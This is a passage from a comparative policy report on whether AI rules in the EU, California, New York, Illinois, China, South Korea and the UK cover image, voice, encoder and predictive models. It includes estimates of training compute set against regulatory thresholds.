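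Neither objection seems decisive. Under recital 97, a model always needs further components to become a usable system, so needing an add-on shouldn't disqualify it, at least when the add-on is a single linear layer. Language models are also accepted as general-purpose even though they are bad at some things. On a plain reading, then, a large encoder with several proven uses probably is a general-purpose model. In practice, its developer can point to the criterion, conclude that the model is out of scope and do nothing, and the question would arise only if the Commission disagreed. The consultation draft would have made it easier to argue for inclusion, because under it a model without text or image output qualified if it was about as general and capable as models with such output.

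TabPFN, a model for tables, raises the same problem. It predicts missing outcomes in any table the user supplies, whether the rows are patients, customers or machine parts. This could be counted as one task, as a lawyer for the developer would surely argue, or as thousands.

### What a developer in scope has to do

The basic duties in Chapter V are mainly about information. The European Commission sets them out in its answers to common questions on the guidelines. A provider, meaning whoever develops a general-purpose model (or has one developed) and releases it under its own name, has to:

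- keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and give it to the AI Office on request;
- give companies that build on the model information about its intended tasks, its technical requirements and its training data, including where the data came from and how the provider selected it;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respect for creators who have opted out of having their work used;
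- publish a summary of the training content;
- appoint a representative in the EU if it is based elsewhere.

For an image generator, the copyright policy and the training summary are likely to be the most contentious duties, since artists and photographers have an interest in knowing whose pictures a developer used. For an encoder inside a medical device, the information for downstream companies would matter most. A developer can avoid that duty by releasing the model openly. A provider that publishes the parameters, the architecture and information on usage, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model for free, need not prepare the two sets of documentation or appoint a representative. It still needs a copyright policy and a training summary. To qualify for the exemption, it must also publish the model's capabilities and limitations, so a device maker would still have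 some information.

The licence must be open, which rules out a ban on commercial use or a requirement to buy a licence above a certain number of users. Hosting the model only on a website that carries advertising counts as charging for it.

A company that adapts a model, for example by fine-tuning an image generator on its own product photographs, becomes a provider with these duties only if the adaptation takes more than about a third of the compute used to train the original. Even then, its duties cover only the change it made. Few modifications currently take that much compute.

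Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to impose fines under these rules of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A company that builds on someone else's model can complain to the AI Office, and The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that a channel for this is open. If a device maker complains that an encoder's developer refuses to hand over documentation, the case might settle the status of encoders.

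### Systemic risk and the problem of comparison

The heavier duties apply to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses. They must also assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Releasing the model under an open licence does not exempt them from any duty.

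A model enters this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the lower threshold, has such capabilities. A provider has two weeks to notify the Commission once it knows that a model will exceed 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of 60 independent experts, which has held its first meeting.

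A model can be classified as posing systemic risk, whether by the compute presumption or by Commission designation, only if it already counts as general-purpose. A model that only forecasts weather would not be presumed to pose systemic risk even if it were trained with 10^26 FLOP, and the Commission could not designate a model that only recommends films, however many people used it.

A company that trains an image generator with more than 10^25 FLOP may argue against the presumption that its model has high-impact capabilities. Whether it succeeds could depend on which models the Commission compares it with. Even the best image generator looks limited compared with all general-purpose models, because it can't write software or carry out a plan, but it would by definition be among the most advanced if compared only with other image generators.

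The wording favours the first comparison, because Article 3(64) refers to "the most advanced models" without dividing them by modality. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* similarly refers to the most advanced general-purpose models. The Commission also emphasises that the bar will rise as capabilities improve, so progress in language models would make it easier for an image model to fall below it. But the word "capabilities" supports a counter-argument. Making a convincing photograph of a real person is a capability, the leading image generators match any other model at it, and the definition doesn't require a model to match the leaders at everything. The Commission's guidelines don't choose between these readings. They only "strongly" advise a provider that contests the presumption to describe the model's input and output modalities, along with its benchmark results, architecture and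 use of tools.

Designation gives the Commission more freedom. The criteria are in Annex XIII of the Act and include, according to recital 111, the quality or size of the training data, the number of business and end users, the input and output modalities, the model's autonomy and scalability, and the tools it can use. Because modality is itself a criterion, the Commission could reasonably give weight to how an image generator compares with other image generators. The number of business users remains one of the criteria, although negotiators removed it as an automatic trigger in December 2023.

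An image generator as widely used as OpenAI's could be a strong candidate for designation as a systemic-risk model because of its reach, but its limited autonomy would count against it. The AI Act Service Desk notes that autonomy and tool use can be decisive when the Commission considers the models behind AI agents. Recital 111 and Article 3(65) are also in some tension. The recital accepts significant impact through reach as an alternative to high-impact capabilities, while the article defines systemic risk as a risk *specific* to those capabilities. A provider that the Commission designated purely because of its millions of users would surely raise this conflict.

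### Language models that also make images or speech

If a chatbot uses a single model to produce text, images and speech, and that model was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, the model meets the criterion through its text alone. Whether image or speech generation would be enough then doesn't matter, and the duties cover the whole model.

It is harder to decide what counts as a single model. The Commission starts from the large pretraining run, the main stage of training that gives a model its general abilities. Any further development by the same company, before or after release, counts as part of the same model. A developer that pretrains a language model and later trains it to draw therefore still has one model. It must update the model's documentation and, if the model poses systemic risk, keep assessing it. The consultation draft would have treated any modification above a certain size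 as a new model, even if the original developer made it.

The result is different if the chatbot passes the user's request to a separate image generator that had its own pretraining run. The product then contains two models, and the image generator has to meet the test by itself. Outsiders may be unable to tell the two arrangements apart, since in both cases the user types a sentence and gets a picture.

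When a developer starts a new model from the parameters of an existing one, the compute behind those parameters counts towards the 10^25 FLOP threshold. An image generator built from a company's largest language model could therefore cross the threshold even if the image training took comparatively little compute. If a model only learns to imitate a larger one, a technique known as distillation, the larger model's compute doesn't count. If a developer uses a language model to caption its training pictures and keeps the captions private, it has to count the compute spent on writing the captions but not the compute used to train the language model.

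Under these rules, the same function can carry very different duties. Chapter V covers a large chatbot that transcribes speech, but not a dedicated transcriber. It also covers the vision encoder inside a multimodal chatbot, but the same encoder released separately would fail the criterion because it generates nothing. The difference is greatest when the chatbot was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. If such a chatbot can produce realistic pictures of real people, its provider has to assess the systemic risks of the whole model, including its pictures. A company with an equally good stand-alone generator below the threshold has to document it, respect copyright and publish a summary of its training data, but Chapter V doesn't require the company to test what the model can be made to draw unless the Commission designates the model as posing systemic risk.

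## Which of these models do laws outside the EU cover?

Few jurisdictions besides the EU apply model-level duties to image generators already in use. Three American states have laws on large models, but they apply only above a size that probably no stand-alone image, voice or predictive model has reached. China sets no minimum size and regulates online services by what their algorithms do, so its rules cover recommenders and voice-cloning services that fall outside the EU's rules on models. South Korea combines labelling duties, a list of sensitive uses and a compute threshold. The United Kingdom relies mainly on its existing regulators.

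### One definition in three American states

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The three laws share their central definitions almost word for word. In the California text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, a "foundation model" is an AI model that meets three conditions together:

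- it is "trained on a broad data set";
- it is "designed for generality of output";
- it is "adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks".

A foundation model is a "frontier model" if its training used more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A 2023 presidential order, since revoked, used the same figure. This threshold is ten times the one above which the EU presumes systemic risk, and a thousand times the European Commission's rough threshold for a general-purpose model. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material modification.

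Anyone who releases a frontier model has to publish a short transparency report on it, covering such things as its release date, intended uses and restrictions. Developers whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments for each new model. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds a yearly audit by an independent third party, starting in 2028. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the audit as a significant step beyond the other two laws. In New York and Illinois, civil penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later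 ones apply only to developers above the revenue threshold.

None of these definitions depends on modality. California and New York define an AI model as a system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, which is broad enough to include a lending model. Modality matters only in the transparency report, where the developer must list the kinds of output the model supports. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* gives text and audio as examples.

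### Which non-language models could qualify

The three-part test sorts the model families roughly as the EU's definition does. An image generator trained on pictures from across the web probably passes, although its developer could argue, as in the EU, that making images is a single task. A transcriber, a film recommender and a lending model fail because their developers did not design them for generality of output.

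The case for covering a vision encoder such as Meta's DINOv3 is stronger under the American test than under the EU's, because the American test doesn't list which outputs count. It requires "generality of output", and the numbers an encoder produces can be used to measure a tree or identify a species, so a regulator could reasonably call the output general.

Probably no stand-alone image, voice or predictive model meets the compute condition yet, so this argument has little practical effect for now. By the Commission's formula, pretraining DINOv3 took about a thousandth of the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Even the whole project took about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, a sixth of the threshold, if Meta used Nvidia H100 chips at half their peak speed. At that speed, passing the threshold would take some 56 million processor-hours, or more than three weeks on 100,000 of these chips. Few companies own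 that many, and they have mostly used them for language models. Developers rarely publish enough information for outsiders to rule out an exception.

The main exception is a model built from a language model. If a company trains its largest language model further so that it can draw or speak, the compute from the original run counts, and the resulting model is a frontier model. An image generator that the company trains separately is not a frontier model, even if users reach both models through the same chat window. A start-up that fine-tunes another company's openly released frontier model to produce voices appears to be outside these laws, because a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to cross the threshold. This is not completely settled, because the rule on counting compute could be read to attribute the original training run to whoever modifies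 the model.

New York briefly had a broader law. Its first version, which the governor signed in December 2025, applied to AI models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of compute to train. It also covered models distilled from them at a cost of more than $5 million. A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* does not mention any requirement in that version that a model be general-purpose, so a large enough recommender or weather model would have qualified. On 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*), the governor signed an amendment that replaced this definition with California's. The change probably affected no existing model, but it removed the one American rule that could later have covered a very large predictive model.

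### What counts as a catastrophe

Even if an image or voice model crossed the threshold, its developer might have little to assess. All three laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder, extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user.

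Theft includes theft by false pretence, but voice fraud would not qualify when a criminal clones the voice, writes the script and makes the call, because a human is overseeing the model. An autonomous agent that ran the same fraud could qualify if the losses from one incident were large enough. A medical model that misread thousands of scans would not qualify, however many patients died, because diagnostic error isn't on the list.

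Among non-language models, biological sequence models come closest to posing the listed hazards, but one trained only on DNA would probably fail the generality test here, as it would in the EU.

From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, considering whether developers can tell in advance that they are covered and whether outsiders can verify it. The legislature also acknowledged that foundation models that are behind the frontier or made by smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in future. Both provisions concern foundation models, so neither suggests that narrow predictive systems will be included.

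An older California law affects today's image and voice developers more. It requires developers of generative AI systems that Californians can use to publish documentation of their training data. The legislative summary on CalMatters mentions no compute threshold, and the duty covers systems released since January 2022. A small company that offers a music generator in California therefore has to publish this documentation, even though SB 53 doesn't apply to it.

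### The federal challenge to state law

As of early December 2026, no federal statute overrides state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on them from a budget bill. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but it can direct lawsuits. According to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), President Trump's order of 11 December 2025 told the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. The Justice Department has since brought that group's work into a wider Super Intelligence Task Force, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*.

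Congress has several proposals. A Senate draft would create a duty of care for AI firms and override state laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). In the House, the FRONTIER Act would apply only to developers who train models above 10^26 operations (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). The bill's original text would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

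Lori Trahan, the Democrat among the bill's two sponsors, is rewriting it so that stricter state laws would survive. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that she may go ahead without her Republican co-author. Her version is more likely to advance once Democrats take control of both chambers in January, though the president could still veto it. On 2 December, Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, still described the states as acting without comprehensive federal legislation.

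The frontier laws barely cover image, voice and predictive models, so what happens to those laws matters little for these models. State rules on how AI is used matter more, and the FRONTIER Act would preserve those that bind deployers and users. The more relevant threat to these rules is a policy statement that the Federal Trade Commission proposed in July 2026. Under it, federal law would implicitly pre-empt a law like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict. Colorado's 2024 act dealt with AI in important decisions about people, such as loans and jobs. In May 2026, before any court had ruled on the legal challenges to the 2024 act, the state replaced it with a version based on notices. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, says the new version drops many important safety and testing requirements. EPIC also disputes that the Commission has any power to pre-empt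 state law.

### China: rules by function

China has no single AI statute like the EU's. Its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, has instead issued rules with other ministries, each for a type of online service. None of them contains a compute threshold or a test of whether a model is general-purpose.

| Rule | In force | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic recommendation provisions | March 2022 | Online services that use algorithms to generate content, personalise feeds, rank items, filter searches or allocate work |
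| Deep synthesis provisions | January 2023 | Services that generate or edit text, images, voices, music, video or virtual scenes |
| Interim measures on generative AI services | August 2023 | Services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China |
| Labelling measures | September 2025 | Visible or audible labels, and hidden ones in file data, on AI-generated content |
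| Rules on human-like interaction services | 2026 | Services that imitate a human personality and interact emotionally with users |

China's recommendation provisions are among the few detailed national rules written for ranking models. A short-video platform must tell users that an algorithm selects what they see and explain the algorithm's basic principles. It must let users switch off personalisation and delete the labels the algorithm has attached to them. It may not use models that lead users into addiction or excessive spending. The provisions also protect children, older people, consumers and delivery workers whose jobs an algorithm assigns.

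If the service can influence public opinion or mobilise people, as most large platforms can, the operator must also file with the algorithm registry within ten working days of launch. It submits its name, the form of the service, the field of application, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and a description for publication. It must also display its filing number. The regulator published its first list in August 2022, with 30 algorithms, including entries from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent.

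Under separate rules from 2018, such a platform also needs a security assessment covering staffing, checks on users' identities, record-keeping, the handling of illegal content, complaints and cooperation with the authorities. The supervision is close, but much of it concerns control over what people can post and read, so a platform could pass with a ranking model that systematically buried job advertisements for women. The recommendation provisions require regular reviews of models, data and results, but the operator carries these out itself.

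A voice-cloning service faces more rules because several regulations cover it. Under the deep synthesis provisions, it must verify users' identities and prompt them to notify anyone whose voice they edit and get that person's separate consent. It must also label imitated voices that could mislead the public and carry out a security assessment of tools that generate or edit faces or voices, itself or through a specialist body. The generative AI measures add duties on training data, including using lawful sources and getting consent for personal information. Since September 2025, the service has also had to add an audible notice or sound signal to the recording and state the recording's origin in the file's metadata.

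The deep synthesis provisions also place some of these duties on "technical supporters", meaning those who supply the technology for somebody else's service. A company that sells a voice-cloning model to an audiobook app has its own duties on training data and security assessment, and may have to file with the registry. These duties come close to regulating the model itself, and they cover a kind of model that the Commission's guidelines would normally leave out of Chapter V.

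China's rules also have gaps. The generative AI measures do not apply to a company that uses an image generator only internally. A transcription service doesn't clearly fall under any of the five rules, and publishing a vision encoder is hard to describe as providing a service. A bank's lending model is subject mainly to the 2021 Personal Information Protection Law, which gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions that significantly affect them and lets them refuse decisions made only by automated means. Fines under the recommendation provisions are small, at 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, although the regulator can also suspend updates to a service and apply heavier penalties from other laws.

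China's rules show that a government can write binding duties for recommenders and voice cloning without deciding whether a model is general-purpose. They are weaker evidence that such duties make the models safer or fairer, because the government designed the rules partly to control information.

### South Korea: uses, outputs and a compute threshold

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, contains three sets of duties that could apply to these models.

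The Act imposes a transparency duty on providers of generative AI, which it defines to include systems that produce sound, images and video as well as text. Providers must tell users in advance that a product uses generative AI and label the output. If synthetic sound, pictures or video would be hard to distinguish from reality, the provider must make clear to the audience that it is synthetic, with some flexibility for artistic work. The duty applies to image generators and voice-cloning services of any size.

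"High-impact" AI means systems used in a list of sensitive areas, much like the EU's high-risk systems. The list includes medical devices, loan screening, hiring, transport and the analysis of biometric data in criminal investigations. A company that supplies such a system must manage its risks, be able to explain its results as far as technically possible, arrange human oversight and keep records. These rules therefore cover a tumour detector and a credit scorer but not a film recommender.

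The Act also places a safety duty on developers of AI systems trained with more than a set amount of compute, which the implementing decree puts at 10^26 FLOP. They must identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life and report the results to the science ministry. The decree narrows this duty with further conditions on how advanced the technology is and how serious its effects could be. Because the wording doesn't require the system to be general, the duty could apply to a very large recommender or weather model that the American and European rules leave out. The same calculation as for the American laws suggests that no such model is covered yet.

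Fines cannot exceed 30 million won (around $20,000), and the government has promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes any. For a large foreign company, the duty to label may affect its reputation more than its finances.

### The United Kingdom: existing regulators

The UK has no general AI statute. In a March 2023 white paper, the government asked existing regulators to apply five principles in their own fields: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and the ability to challenge a decision. The principles aren't binding, so what a developer must do depends on older law and who enforces it.

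Predictive models are comparatively well covered under this arrangement. Software that detects tumours is a medical device, and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency oversees it. The Financial Conduct Authority regulates how lenders that use scoring models treat customers, and equality and data protection law covers unfair decisions. The Online Safety Act 2023, which the communications regulator Ofcom enforces, covers recommenders. Platforms must assess how their algorithms could spread illegal content, and services likely to be used by children must keep harmful material out of children's feeds.

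The UK has no specific rules for image and voice generation models themselves. Criminal law on intimate images and fraud applies to people who misuse them. Data protection law comes closest to imposing a duty on developers, because training a model on photographs of faces or recordings of voices usually involves processing personal data, which requires a legal basis. The government's AI Security Institute tests advanced models, but it relies on agreement with developers and has concentrated on the most capable general systems.

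The British approach is weakest where several regulated products depend on one supplier. If a flaw in a vision encoder affected a scanner, a car and a security camera, three authorities could act against the three manufacturers, but none of those authorities has a general power to make the encoder's developer hand over its training records or correct the model.

### The laws side by side

The table shows where each set of rules places a duty. Model duties come from model-level rules, use duties come from use-level rules, and output duties concern labelling or the content itself. The American column includes only the three frontier laws, so it omits California's training-data law and the federal rules on lending and medical devices. The British column lists general and sectoral law because there are no other rules to include. "None" means that no rule discussed here is aimed at that kind of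 model.

| Model family | EU | California, New York, Illinois | China | South Korea | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image and video generators | Model duty and output duty | Model duty only above 10^26 FLOP | Output duty, and some duties on suppliers | Output duty | Output duty, mainly criminal law |
| Voice cloning | Output duty | None, unless part of a frontier model | Output duty, and some duties on suppliers | Output duty | Use duty, from data protection and fraud law |
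| Speech transcription | None | None, unless part of a frontier model | None | None | None |
| Vision encoders | None in practice | Arguably a model duty above 10^26 FLOP | None | None | None |
| Recommenders | Use duty, under the Digital Services Act | None | Use duty, with registration | None below 10^26 FLOP | Use duty, under the Online Safety Act |
| Lending and medical diagnosis | Use duty, from December 2027 or August 2028 | None | Use duty, mainly from older law | Use duty | Use duty, from older law |
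| Weather forecasting and DNA models | None | None | None | None below 10^26 FLOP | None |

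## Would thresholds based on training compute catch these models?

Thresholds based on training compute would catch only a few of these models, most of them video generators. Probably no stand-alone model has reached the 10^26 FLOP threshold in American state law, although a large video generator could be close. A few video generators have probably passed the EU's threshold of 10^25. The Commission also uses a lower figure, 10^23, as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose. The known figures for image generators are very near it, and the best-known speech recogniser is far below it. These comparisons are all estimates, because few developers publish their training compute.

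### From processor-hours to FLOP

The simplest way to estimate training compute starts with the hardware. The European Commission gives this formula in the annex to its guidelines:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is the number of seconds they ran, H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U is the share of that speed the chips reached on average. Some developers publish the product of N and L in processor-hours. An outsider then only has to convert hours to seconds, look up the chip's peak speed and assume a value for U.

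One of the annex's worked examples is a language model with a billion parameters. Its developer reported 370,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips, which have a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second, and the Commission assumes that they ran at half that speed:

370,000 × 3,600 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.5 ≈ 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP

The Commission gives 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, a negligible difference. The same calculation gives about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP for the annex's only image generator, which ran on older, slower chips.

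Utilisation is the least certain figure in both calculations. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, puts it at 20% to 60% for language models. At 20%, training the image generator took about 4 × 10^22 FLOP, and at 60% about 1.3 × 10^23. Any utilisation below 46% puts the model under the Commission's 10^23 threshold, so the only image model the Commission considered when it set the threshold could fall below it.

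The other method is to count operations from the model's design. For each token, passing data forward through a network takes about two FLOP per parameter, and the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about four. Together they give the 6 in the Commission's formula for language models. The formula fails for convolutional networks, an older design for vision models, because they reuse the same parameters at every position in an image. The compute they need depends on the size of the image as well as the number of parameters.

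An outsider can estimate the training compute of Meta's image encoder DINOv3 by counting operations. One forward pass on an image of 256 by 256 pixels takes 3.55 trillion FLOP. At each training step, the teacher network processes two large crops of every image forwards, and the student network processes them forwards and backwards, which takes three times as much compute. If the large crops are 256 pixels wide, that makes 28.4 trillion FLOP per image. With 4,096 images a step and a million steps, the total is about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, not counting the eight small crops. The hardware formula gives 1.1 × 10^23 if Meta used H100 chips. The model has therefore probably passed 10^23, but it fails the Commission's criterion because it generates nothing.

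Whichever method a developer uses, it has to decide which computation to count. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, is an extreme example. According to Erben and colleagues, searching for each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while training the network on that move took about 10^11. Leaving out the search would make the total several hundred times smaller. Erben and colleagues would include the search, because it produced training data that suited only that network at that point in its training.

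A threshold on the compute used in a single training run would be hard to apply to recommenders that platforms already keep retraining on new clicks. Erben and colleagues warn that if developers update a model continuously, its compute accumulates with no clear start or end.

*AI's Never Just One Thing*, a report on the cost of AI published on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, uses a rate of $2 an hour for an H100. At that price and half of peak speed, the computing needed to reach the three thresholds would cost the following.

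| Training compute | H100-hours | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | 56,000 | $110,000 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 5.6 million | $11 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 56 million | $110 million |

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, estimate that 10^25 operations of training compute cost $7 million and 10^26 cost $70 million, assuming a price they call rather optimistic. Even at a higher price, a university department or a small company could afford 10^23 operations but not 10^26.

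### Where the model families fall

| Model | Kind | Training compute (FLOP) | Lines passed | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 | Image generator | Under 10^23 | None | Relies on reported compute |
| Generator in the Commission's annex | Image generator | About 1.1 × 10^23 | 10^23, barely | Utilisation |
| Movie Gen (Meta) | Video generator | Slightly under 10^25 | 10^23 | Relies on reported compute |
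| Sora (OpenAI), Veo 2 and Veo 3 (Google) | Video generators | Over 10^25 | 10^23, probably 10^25 | Could be wrong by a factor of 30 |
| Whisper (OpenAI) | Speech recogniser | Roughly 4 × 10^21 | None | Converted from a rough cost |
| DINOv3 (Meta) | Vision encoder | 1.1 to 1.2 × 10^23 | 10^23, barely | Type of chip, size of crops |
| ESM3 (EvolutionaryScale) | Protein model | 1.1 × 10^24 | 10^23 | Developer's own figure |
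| Evo 2 (Arc Institute) | DNA model | About 2 × 10^24 | 10^23 | Approximate formula |

The figure for Whisper is based on *AI's Never Just One Thing*, which puts the cost of training it today at a few thousand dollars at most. At $2 an hour, $5,000 buys 2,500 H100-hours, or about 4 × 10^21 FLOP. Whisper would stay below the thresholds even if this estimate were several times too low. The figure hardly matters in the EU, since the Commission excludes models that only transcribe speech.

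Stable Diffusion 3 is a harder case for the EU because it generates images from text, but Epoch AI cites reported training compute of less than 10^23 FLOP. A developer that trained a similar model today could conclude that the model does not meet the Commission's criterion and therefore needs no copyright policy or public summary of its training images. But an illustrator whose work is in the training set has the same interest in knowing about it whether the training run took 9 × 10^22 or 11 × 10^22 FLOP.

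Video generators are the only stand-alone models in the table with a serious chance of being above 10^25. Epoch AI's list of 33 models above 10^25 contains 30 language models and three video generators. Epoch also searched for audio, biological and game-playing models at that scale and found no publicly disclosed ones. The list ends in mid-2025, and compute for the largest training runs has been growing four- or five-fold a year, so several more video generators have probably passed 10^25 since.

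The training compute of a model built from a language model includes the compute used to train the language model, plus any extra training. If a developer trained the parts separately and then fused them, Erben and colleagues would add the totals. If the developer freezes the language model and trains only the new part, each frozen parameter still requires four FLOP per token, compared with six if it were being trained.

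### Epoch's search for large video models

Epoch AI could not find large video models in the way it finds large language models. When a language model's developer discloses nothing, Epoch estimates the model's training compute from its test scores. For each test, it fits a curve to the scores of models with known training compute, then uses the curve to estimate the undisclosed model's compute. When Epoch left out each known model in turn and estimated its compute from the others, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

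No standard tests exist for leading image and video generators. Google, for example, presented Veo 2 by showing how often people preferred its clips to those of competitors. Epoch therefore compared each leading service with a model whose training compute was known. For video, this was Meta's Movie Gen, reported at slightly under 10^25 FLOP. If a rival came out within a year of Movie Gen and looked worse, Epoch assumed that it had used less compute. Epoch put Sora and Veo 2 above 10^25 FLOP because they did better in preference tests and leaderboards and their developers had more computing power than Meta had used for Movie Gen. It could not rule out that two other strong performers, Kling and Seedance, were also above 10^25.

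Epoch concluded that no image generator was known to have used more than 10^25 FLOP in training. Its reference point for image generators was Stable Diffusion 3. By mid-2025, some of the top-ranked image generators, such as Recraft V3, came from developers that probably could not have afforded that much compute.

Epoch AI labels its estimates for Sora and Veo "speculative", meaning that the true figure may be up to 30 times larger or smaller. A model estimated at 10^25 could therefore have used anywhere from about 3 × 10^23 to 3 × 10^26. Epoch's published range for Sora Turbo, a faster version of Sora, was narrower, at 10^24 to 10^26, but the EU threshold falls in the middle of that range and the American threshold at its upper end. An outsider can't tell from this range whether Sora Turbo is above the EU threshold.

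The AI Office can ask for the provider's records, but it would need a reason to do so. Erben and colleagues suggest looking for models that perform suspiciously well for the compute their developers declare. That check requires standard tests, which video generators lack.

Epoch's method also assumes that, among models of similar age, those that produce better video used more training compute. That may well be true, but estimates based on this assumption are not evidence that compute predicts what a video model can do.

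### Does compute track risk outside language?

Heim and Koessler defend training compute as a first filter for general-purpose models. A developer can estimate it before training starts, so a regulator can ask for precautions, such as protection against theft, before the model exists. Cloud companies can check it without seeing the model's design or data. A compute threshold is hard to evade, because a developer that uses less compute with the same methods gets a worse model. Since compute costs money, a high threshold leaves out most small firms.

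Compute thresholds rely on an indirect link between compute and risk. More compute lowers a model's loss, the error that training tries to reduce. Lower loss usually brings more capabilities, and a more capable model is usually riskier. Each of these links is loose, so the overall link between compute and risk is looser still. For example, if the correlation at each of the three steps were 0.8 and the errors at each step were unrelated, the correlation between compute and risk would be only about 0.5.

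For this reason they would attach only fairly light duties to the threshold itself, such as notifying the regulator, testing the model and assessing its risks. The test results would then determine which safeguards to require. They compare this with the US Environmental Protection Agency, which first checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration and only then does a full risk assessment.

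Sara Hooker, who headed the research arm of the AI developer Cohere, called hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" in a 2024 essay quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a briefing for policymakers that draws on the essay, contrasts them with thresholds that work, such as the one for low birth weight. Doctors use that cut-off because they have good evidence of how weight relates to harm. The briefing argues that better data, a better design or more work after pretraining can make an AI model more capable without more training compute, and that the risk also depends on the data and on where people use the model.

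Some of Cohere's evidence only weakly supports its conclusion. Cohere notes in its briefing that Google used 16,000 processor cores to recognise cats in images in 2012, and that a year later a team did the same task with two cores and four graphics chips. But graphics chips do far more arithmetic per second, so the example mainly shows that the same arithmetic could be done with less hardware. Cohere also lists small language models that beat much larger ones, such as Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters against Falcon with 180 billion. But these sizes are parameter counts, and training a small model on more text closes part of the gap in compute. As a developer, Cohere also has an interest in the outcome.

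The underlying point is still good, and Heim and Koessler largely accept it. They disagree about what to do with a poor proxy when better ones, such as tests of what a model can do, are available only after training. For language models, I think their case for using compute as a filter is stronger, provided the duties attached to it stay light and the regulator can lift them.

 Outside language, the argument has to begin again, because the evidence that compute predicts capability comes mainly from language models.

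Heim and Koessler suggest setting a threshold for a specialised field only if the relationship between compute and capability holds there and the threshold would not cover more developers than anyone can supervise. That relationship is weak for image generators, since developers with modest budgets reach the top of the leaderboards. It is little stronger for vision encoders, since the larger model did not reliably perform better in the medical tests of DINOv3 or in the contest on outdoor scenes. The relationship looks plausible for video, but the estimates that suggest it are based on assuming it.

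Thresholds based on training compute fail most clearly with predictive models. The harm a lending model does depends on how many people it assesses, which records it was trained on and what the bank does with the score. A model small enough to train on a laptop can wrongly reject applicants as consistently as a large one.

One recent objection to thresholds applies less to these models than to chatbots. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that a developer can make a model below the threshold as powerful as one above it by using far more compute each time someone uses the model. This helps reasoning models because they can work on a problem for longer, but transcription and credit-scoring models have much less to gain from the extra compute.

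### The dispute over the EU's 10^25

Negotiators settled on 10^25 operations in December 2023, when few models had passed that threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above it by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10^26. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, with a plausible range of 61 to 528. The two forecasts use different methods, but both imply that a fixed threshold will soon cover more models than a small office can examine closely.

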